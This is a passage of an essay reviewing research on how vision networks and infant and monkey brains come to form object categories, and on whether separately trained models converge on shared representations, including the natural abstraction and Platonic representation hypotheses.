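In an experiment that Michael Arcaro and colleagues published in 2017, people raised macaques from birth while wearing masks that hid their faces but left their hands and bodies visible. Dividers kept the monkeys from seeing other monkeys, though they could hear and smell them. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes how brain scans after a year found no face regions in the part of the cortex that normally has them, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places. When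 the monkeys later saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

The two experiments measured different things. Xu and colleagues looked for units in AlexNet that respond more to faces than to other objects, and such units can form a "module" without being clustered. The monkeys' brain scans averaged over many thousands of neighbouring cells, so they could detect a face region only if face cells were clustered. The monkeys could have had scattered face cells that the scans missed.

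The standard for selectivity also matters, since some units pass a lenient test for faces before any training. Baek and colleagues found such units, then trained their networks on 500 ImageNet categories chosen because they contained no recognisable faces. Selectivity for faces fell below its level before training, apparently because learning the other categories had put the units to different use.

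In all these results, selectivity for faces weakens when there are no faces to learn from. The results differ on whether any selectivity remains, and much of that difference probably comes from some tests being harder to pass than others. Researchers could help settle the question by recording from single cells in face-deprived monkeys, or by taking a network whose units have positions on a sheet, like that of Margalit and colleagues, and training it on pictures without faces.

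People blind from birth develop a face-selective area, which Baek and colleagues mention as another apparent conflict. But blind people can learn the shape of a face by touch, so they haven't been deprived of all experience of faces. The finding suggests that something other than visual experience helps determine where the area forms, though experience of some kind may still be necessary.

### A child's view

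A camera on a baby's head records whatever is in front of the baby, not just what someone chose to photograph. In 2020 Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake trained networks on video from three young children who had worn head cameras for a couple of hours a week. They cut the video into short episodes and trained a network to predict which episode each frame came from. Frames from the same few minutes therefore got similar embeddings, and a linear probe could identify many of the everyday things around the child from those embeddings.

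Orhan and Lake followed this in 2024 by training networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, recorded over two years. Averaged over a range of tests, their best networks scored about 70% as high as a strong network trained on ImageNet. Video from each of the other two children gave similar results. The networks learned broad categories without labels, but they were less focused on objects than networks trained on ImageNet.

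BabyView, a larger collection released in 2024, has several hundred hours of sharper video from many more children. Networks improved when trained on more of this video, but they still recognised objects much worse than networks trained on curated photographs.

Some of this gap comes from what the tests cover. A child may see one crib from a thousand angles and never see a padlock or a Pekinese, but a test built from photographers' pictures barely measures knowledge of that crib. The video is also a poor substitute for what a child sees, since a head camera doesn't record where the eyes are pointing, and a parent decides when to switch it on. Given these limits, 70% is substantial. It shows that a model can learn broad visual categories without tidy photographs of single objects, though it may need them for fine ones.

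### Categories in the brain at two months

A brain-imaging study, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that babies have some of these categories very early. The team scanned awake infants while they looked at pictures, and obtained usable data from 101 of them at two months and 44 at nine months. The pictures showed three examples each of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, trees, towels and shopping carts. The team left out faces to avoid things for which people may have specialized mechanisms.

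The team measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for every pair of pictures. At two months, the patterns in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, were more alike for two pictures of the same category than for pictures of different categories. This held after the team allowed for size, colour, elongation and compactness. The division between animals and other things was weak at two months, with a correlation of 0.20, but the correlation rose to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. A region on the side of the brain that responds to objects in adults showed no such organisation in the babies.

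The team then made the same table of similarities from AlexNet's activations. At every age the brain matched a trained network better than an untrained one, whether or not the network had learned with labels. O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that features like those in two-month-old brains can be learned from the statistics of visual input.

The team leaves open whether babies do learn the categories that way. Two-month-olds see poorly and have had little experience, which makes some inborn preparation plausible. But a baby who is awake for about eight hours a day has had nearly 500 hours of visual input by two months, more than twice as much as the video in Orhan and Lake's experiment. The comparison is rough, since the video was sharper than a newborn's sight and came from an older child who moved about. Still, the babies' age alone can't rule out learning.

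The word "category" also calls for caution. Four simple properties don't cover every visible feature that three cats share, such as the texture of their fur. The team had also picked pictures that produced distinct responses in adult brains. At every age, the brain grouped rubber ducks with the animals, so it sorts more by whether something looks like an animal than by whether it is one.

Heather Kosakowski also reported category regions for faces, places and bodies in infants between two and nine months old, at the Vision Sciences Society's 2023 symposium *The development of categorical object representations*. In Arcaro's view, primates are born with a rough layout in which each part of the cortex favours certain simple shapes and a certain part of the visual field. Experience then makes each part selective for whatever the animal often sees there. This fits the masked-carer experiment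 well, because the hand and body regions formed in their normal places, while the face regions did not form without exposure to faces.

### Fractals, noise and generated pictures

Some researchers have trained networks on images that don't depict the world. In 2020 Hirokatsu Kataoka and colleagues generated fractals from mathematical formulas and trained a network to tell which formula had produced each one. After further training on labelled photographs, it did better on some tests, but not most, than a network first trained on ImageNet or a large collection of scenes. A year later, Manel Baradad and colleagues trained networks on several kinds of random pattern, using a contrastive objective. They found that the patterns needed to be varied and to share some structure with real photographs, but did not need to look realistic.

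Fractal images contain no cats, so networks trained on them can't have learned to group cats from examples. The features that carry over to photographs are more general: edges, contours, textures and the ways they combine. Yuki Asano and colleagues found a similar limit in 2019 when they trained networks on heavily altered crops of one photograph. The first few layers were as good as those trained on millions of images, but the deeper layers were not. Features that respond to whole kinds of thing, which are mostly in later layers, therefore depend much more on what is in the pictures than early features do, which depend on it very little.

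Image generators learn from photographs, so replacing photographs with generated pictures in training will leave most of the photographers' habits in place. Zeng and colleagues trained one generator on each of their three collections, then trained a network to identify which collection each picture's generator had learned from. The network was right 77.6% of the time, nearly as often as with real pictures.

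### When a frequency is a fact about the world

When a network learns how common something is, it can be learning about both the dataset and the world. Faces are common in photographs because people like to photograph each other, but they are also common in what a baby sees, for reasons that have nothing to do with cameras.

No collection has the correct frequencies, because there is no single population of views to sample from. Cameras spread evenly over the Earth would mostly photograph open water. Their images would represent the planet's surface accurately but teach a network almost nothing about cats, which would still be a natural kind. The clustering step for DINOv3 made the collection a less accurate record of how often people post each subject, yet the network became much better at telling species apart. How common something is in a collection affects whether a network will learn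 to categorize it, but doesn't determine whether the category is a natural one.

The effect of how often things appear together is harder to judge, because it determines what a category contains as well as whether a network has the chance to learn it. In a surprising recent example, *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names, along with some invented words, on 96 background photographs. They measured how each word changed a network's embedding compared with a scrambled patch in the same place. For each of 60 countries, they checked whether the capital was among the ten words whose effects were most similar to that of the country's name. In the two largest DINOv3 networks, this was true for 60% of the countries, compared with less than 1% expected by chance.

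The networks had never received captions and had seen words only as shapes in pictures, such as on signs and packaging. The largest DINOv2 network didn't pass for any of the countries, and the words closest to "germany" in its embeddings included "meatloaf" and "gatorade". The smallest DINOv3 network tested didn't pass for any either, so a large network seems necessary. Gjølbye and colleagues didn't trace which photographs were responsible, but presumably "Germany" and "Berlin" tend to appear in similar surroundings.

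Berlin is the capital of Germany because people made it so. The network could pick up a trace of this fact only because people write the two names on things and photograph them. The association between the names is a dataset statistic that reflects a fact outside the dataset. The link between leatherbacks and sand also reflects such a fact, since the females nest on beaches, but it is misleading if extended to turtles in general.

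New examples collected in another way show the difference between the two cases. An atlas would confirm the link between Berlin and Germany without any photographs. Pictures taken by divers, or by cameras fixed to turtles' shells, would show whether a network's turtle feature responds to turtles or to beaches.

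## Whether networks that agree have found something in the world

Fresh photographs are one way to check a learned category. Another is to train a second network and see whether it learns the same one. Researchers call the degree to which separately trained networks arrive at the same features universality, and many of them treat it as evidence about the world. Their argument has three steps:

1. Separately trained networks arrive at the same features.
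2. The best explanation is that the world has a structure that any good learner will find.
3. So the shared features track that structure.

We can reason about networks that agree as we do about witnesses who agree. If ten strangers all describe a red car, there was probably a red car. But if all ten saw it through the same tinted window, the colour may have come from the glass. Nearly all image networks learn from photographs that people took, chose and posted online, so their agreement may come from those choices. Running many methods on the same data, as Buckner suggests, can't expose an artefact of the data itself.

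A feature can reflect a real fact even if other networks lack it. For example, the largest DINOv3 networks linked countries with their capitals, but the largest DINOv2 network did not.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One version of the argument comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the researcher John Wentworth claims that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself. He also claims that these simple summaries are the objects and concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones.

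A gear, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, but they affect the rest of the machine almost entirely through how fast the gear turns. Any part of the gear is enough to calculate that speed. A patch 2 cm from the axis moving at 10 cm per second gives 10/2 = 5 radians per second, and a patch 4 cm out moving at 20 cm per second gives 20/4 = 5 as well. Wentworth came to define natural abstractions in terms of this kind of redundant information, which many separate parts of a system carry. The jitter of one particular atom can't be inferred from the rest of the gear, so a learner is unlikely to track it and would gain little by doing so.

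His "telephone theorem" explains why so little information travels far. Suppose a chain of people pass on two yes-or-no messages. Everyone copies the first message perfectly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. The second message's correlation with the original shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, so after 20 steps it is about 0.01. In general, information about the start of a chain never increases from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, the remaining information passes from step to step almost without loss.

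If the hypothesis is true, an AI system will learn roughly the concepts that people use, and people will be able to specify those concepts precisely. Researchers could then search a network for a human concept with some confidence of finding it, and perhaps direct the system towards it. Wentworth expects the things people care about to be natural abstractions, though he is less sure about human values themselves.

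"Natural" is a weaker requirement here than in the debate about natural kinds. Wentworth accepts that a category can become a natural abstraction because influential people use it, which makes it useful for predicting what happens elsewhere. "Portrait" would probably qualify, so even if networks converged on natural abstractions, some of these would be human inventions.

### Objections and replies

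Readers objected in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that people have nearly identical brains, yet different cultures use different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for instance, track a voyage by picturing how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moves against the stars. Western anthropologists found this method as hard to understand as the navigators found Western maps. One commenter therefore separates the claim that there is a single natural set of concepts from the weaker claim that useful concepts are few enough for an AI system's concepts to include ours.

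Wentworth replied that people can use different natural abstractions, but that the possible ones are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. A tribe on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who have one won't have slightly different versions of it, which is why we can learn a word from a few examples. This is a reasonable account of snow, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If two networks learn different features, a defender can say that each has learned a different part of the natural set.

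Another commenter pointed out that the best lossy compression of a file depends on what the file is for, while the best lossless compression does not. Every image network discards most of what is in a photograph, so a network trained to match two crops will keep different information from one trained to remove noise, even if both learn from the same world.

Critics who worked through Wentworth's proofs found more technical problems. His results concern how much information something carries, not how it is stored. An encrypted photograph of a cat carries all the information in the original but is useless to anyone without the key. Two networks could carry the same information about cats in forms that nobody can translate into each other. Wentworth agreed, and said this problem had become his main project. He also agreed that his theorems describe infinite limits, while real systems are finite.

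Wentworth and the critics disagreed about whether the definitions depend on how someone chooses to describe a system. Wentworth thinks physics settles this. Things mostly affect their neighbours, so it makes sense to describe the world one small region at a time. The critics replied that physicists also describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, which mixes information from distant places. This reply seems fair, and it is the same difficulty Sterkenburg raised about clustering.

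The critics also worried that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, since he regards the hypothesis as an empirical claim. He answered that he had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he wanted to get the theory right before building a case that would convince others. The theoretical work has continued. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists later papers, including one by Wentworth and David Lorell on hidden variables that stay stable across different ways of describing the world.

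### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) have since run a large test of universality, though not of Wentworth's theory in particular. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, they compared 162 models, including convolutional networks and transformers. Some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone. Each model processed the same 22,248 photographs from the THINGS collection, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object.

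Unit 12 in one network has no particular connection with unit 12 in another, so the team compared which photographs each model represents as alike. They defined the similarity of photographs i and j in a model as

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where zᵢ is the embedding of photograph i and σ sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. They then gave each photograph 50 numbers, none of them negative, and adjusted these to make WWᵀ as close as possible to S, where W is the table of all the numbers. Each column of W is called a dimension. If two cats score 0.9 and 0.8 on one dimension, that dimension contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to their similarity.

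In every model, a dimension is therefore a list of scores for the same photographs, so the team could compare two dimensions by their squared cosine similarity. For example, four photographs might show a cat on grass, a cat in snow, a car on grass and a car in snow. If a dimension in one model has scores (1, 0.9, 0, 0) and a dimension in another has scores (0.8, 1, 0.1, 0), their squared cosine similarity is 0.97, and both evidently pick out cats. Comparing the first with a dimension for grass, (1, 0, 1, 0), gives 0.28. Dimensions without negative scores overlap to some extent even when unrelated, so the team corrected for chance using shuffled photographs.

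For each pair of models, they matched the 50 dimensions one to one so as to maximize total similarity. A dimension's universality is its average corrected similarity to its partners in the other 161 models.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. Even the most widely shared dimension scored well below 0.84, the typical agreement between repeated runs of the analysis on a single model. Eighty percent of the models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

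Volunteers then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest scores on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. About 78% of the least universal dimensions were uninterpretable ("neither"), compared with 4% of the most universal. An object or concept was involved in 80% of the most universal dimensions.

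A measure that didn't rely on volunteers gave a similar result. For the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in scores was between kinds of object, such as cats and chairs. For the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object.

Mahner and colleagues tested whether shared dimensions matter more to a model than the others by removing each dimension in turn and measuring how much worse the rest accounted for the model's similarities. The loss was almost unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01. Dimensions that few other models have, and that people mostly can't interpret, matter just as much in determining which photographs a model treats as alike.

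### What the comparisons between models rule out

Mahner and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in one respect and concluded that neither architecture, training objective, nor training data explains universality. They also found no reliable link between universality and a model's size or its accuracy on ImageNet.

| What differed | Models compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
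| Architecture | 64 | Not significant |
| Type of self-supervised objective | 10 | Higher for contrastive and related methods, but not significant after correction |
| Images alone, captions or both | 9 | Lower for captions alone, but not significant |
| ImageNet with 1,000 categories or about 22,000 | 12 | None found |
| Source of captioned web images | 7 | Less variation than in random groups of seven models |
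| Training task, with the same images | 23 | Large |
| Faces or varied objects | 4 | 0.056 for faces, 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

The conclusion is stronger than these results justify. Several of the groups are very small, and a comparison of nine or ten models can easily miss a real effect. The difference between types of self-supervised objective was large, at 1.76 standard deviations, but narrowly missed statistical significance.

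The last two comparisons also found effects. The 23 models in the training-task comparison come from Taskonomy, a project that trained the same network design for many different tasks on pictures of building interiors. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise had the least. All the Taskonomy groups averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, whereas the median for all 162 models was 0.22. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrow training tasks. But the pictures may matter just as much, since a network trained only on rooms has had little chance to learn about animals or food.

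A more cautious reading is that it makes little difference which large collection of web photographs a model learns from. Learning from only faces, or perhaps only rooms, makes much more difference. We would expect this if the shared dimensions came from things all the web collections contain.

### Shared units and shared sparse features

Some of the agreement between networks extends to individual units. In 2023 Amil Dravid and colleagues found units that respond to similar visual concepts in models with different designs, tasks and training data, and called them "Rosetta Neurons" (described in Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave*). But two units can match closely without either being a good detector of a category. For example, both might respond to most cats but also to pale fur and cushions, in which case the feature they share is not "cat".

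The same search is possible with sparse autoencoders. According to Mahner and colleagues, Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on a few models at once to get one set of directions, or dictionary, for all of them. This avoids having to compare separate dictionaries, which can differ between two runs on the same network. However, training an autoencoder on several models favors features that fit all of them, so the dictionary shows what the models share more reliably than how much they share.

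### The Platonic representation hypothesis

All this evidence concerns models that process images. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much more ambitious Platonic representation hypothesis. As Koepke and colleagues explain it, the hypothesis predicts that networks will converge on one representation of the underlying world as they grow larger and learn from more data, whether they learn from pictures, text or sound. The name refers to Plato's theory that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

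Agreement between a vision model and a language model would be better evidence than agreement between two vision models, because a model trained only on text can't have learned a camera's colours or the traces that resizing leaves in a photograph.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures with the nearest embeddings in a vision model. They then found the 10 captions nearest to its own caption in a language model, and counted how many of them belonged to those 10 pictures. If three did, the score was 3/10. More capable language models tended to have higher scores.

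The scores were low even on this small set. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA and found an average score of 0.135, or a little over one shared neighbour in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. When they searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 queries among 15 million pictures and captions, the score fell to 0.008.

In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles as neighbours, and these will be its neighbours in both the vision model and the language model. With millions of photographs, its nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car, which is just as sensible. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept far more of their agreement as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't necessarily eliminate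 agreement.

When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest 10 items, agreement between vision and language models stayed about the same at every collection size. In a collection of 15 million, the nearest 1% is 150,000 items. Two models can agree on these by both placing cars near cars, even if they differ on which cars are most alike.

The trend that had suggested convergence, with more capable language models agreeing better with DINOv2, also depends on this coarse measure. With a million items, the trend appeared when the team compared the nearest 1% of neighbours, but it was no longer noticeable when they compared only the nearest 10. Even in the original set-up, newer language models with higher scores on reasoning tests didn't continue the trend, though it partly continued when the team measured ability by how well models predict text.

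Poor captions explain only some of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they then compared how two models rank all pairs of photographs by similarity, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models.

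They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their figures don't fully fit this conclusion. Within single ImageNet categories, agreement reached 77% to 85% of the level for vision models, higher than for the collection as a whole, so the disagreement can't all be about fine distinctions such as those between one cat and another.

### Correcting for the size of the models

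The way similarity is measured may also make larger models seem to agree more. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with model size even when the embeddings are unrelated.

Wide embeddings can raise some measures of similarity even when the models are unrelated. If two models have independent random embeddings with dₓ and dᵧ numbers for each of n items, the expected total of the squared covariances between them is dₓdᵧ/(n − 1). With 1,024 items and 1,024 numbers per embedding, that is about 1,025 instead of 0. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons.

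Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They took the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, τ, as the new zero point:

corrected score = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score and 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a small model has a score of 0.40 and its τ is 0.30, while a large model has a score of 0.60 and its τ is 0.53. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.15, so nearly all of the large model's apparent advantage was due to its size.

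They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, again with 1,024 pictures and captions. For one widely used measure of overall similarity, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, so some correlation remained. For the measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Vision models agreed more with abler language models on which items are neighbours, but the trend was weaker for how far apart items are.

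Gröger and colleagues say this refines rather than refutes the Platonic hypothesis, and they propose an "Aristotelian" version in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. But Koepke and colleagues regard these neighbourhoods as coarse, since 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection. On their reading, the neighbourhoods that survived the correction are the same broad groups that survived the move to 15 million items. This reading best reconciles the two studies. The current evidence supports convergence on little more than roughly what kind of thing a picture shows.

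That is a problem for the Platonic hypothesis, but less of a problem for Wentworth's. He predicts that different learners will share a limited set of simple summaries, and "car" could be one of them even if two models differ on which cars are most alike.

### Other reasons for networks to agree

If networks do agree on broad kinds of thing, the structure of the world could be the cause. There are at least four other possible causes, and the evidence against some is much stronger than the evidence against others.

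Similar architecture is the easiest explanation for the agreement to set aside. Untrained networks have the same designs as trained ones, but Mahner and colleagues scored them near the bottom of the scale. Architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the shared dimensions. It could still influence what a network learns from its data, but the comparison of 64 models found no significant effect. All of these designs start from the same grid of pixels, though, so the test covers only a small part of the possible ways to process an image.

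Shared photographs are harder to rule out as an explanation for the agreement. Many of the 162 models learned from ImageNet, and most of the others from large web collections with similar subjects. Language models don't share the photographs, but people write about the things they photograph. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect the coarse agreement they found. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal noted that training a system on pictures with English captions encourages it to learn the concepts of English speakers. The commenter offered this as grounds for optimism about AI, but it also makes such a system's agreement with people weaker evidence about the world.

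The best evidence against this explanation comes from animals, whose visual experience is nothing like a collection of web images. Mahner and colleagues used the models' dimensions to predict recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen THINGS photographs. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recordings better, and the correlation between universality and prediction accuracy was 0.74. Some of this correlation may come from the Taskonomy models, which have low universality and may also be poor models of the brain. But within individual models, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the recordings better than the other half.

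Results with people were similar. The team used each model to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Predictions from the more universal half of the dimensions were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference between the halves is real but modest, and even the more universal half failed to predict most of people's choices.

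Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that had received extra training to match human judgements of similarity, and found that universality had risen in eight of them. We would expect this if people and networks have both discovered structure in the world, but also if most of the 162 models already leaned towards human categories because people built them for tasks that people care about, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

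Photographers' habit of centring one object might also produce agreement. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. The ranking of models by universality was much the same, with a correlation of 0.81, so the result doesn't depend on neatly framed test pictures. But the framing of the training pictures could still matter, because the same models had already learned from photographers' usual choices. The networks that Orhan and Lake trained on untidy video from a child's head camera are more relevant here, and they did learn broad categories.

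The choice of test images is the most serious difficulty for the 162-model study. THINGS covers 1,854 kinds of object that people have names for, so differences between named objects account for much of the variation in the collection. The analysis will probably miss a feature that hardly varies across the test photographs, because that feature can't contribute much to the similarities between them. For example, if every network had learned to distinguish ten kinds of cloud, test images without clouds would not reveal it. So it is not very surprising that the shared dimensions were mostly ones people could interpret.

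Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, showed that agreement between vision and language models can depend heavily on the choice of pictures. They rotated the embeddings of four vision models to match one another as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the embeddings remained for each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. Agreement with language models was up to twice as high on the pictures where the vision models agreed most as on those where they agreed least. Two of the four models had learned from captions, which may have biased the selection towards pictures that are easy to describe. But the effect also appeared for DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder, neither of which learned from text.

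Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what the pictures on which networks agree closely have in common. If they mostly show single, familiar objects, then a convergence score partly measures how many such pictures are in the test. If they include scenes that people find hard to name, there is a stronger case that the networks have found structure in the world.

Mahner and colleagues suggest testing universality on images with little human relevance. Microscope images of plankton would be a good choice. Researchers could train separate networks on images from different oceans and instruments, then look for features that the networks share and nobody has named. If those features also predicted something the images don't show, such as the organisms' genes or what they eat, human habits of naming and framing would be a very poor explanation for the agreement.
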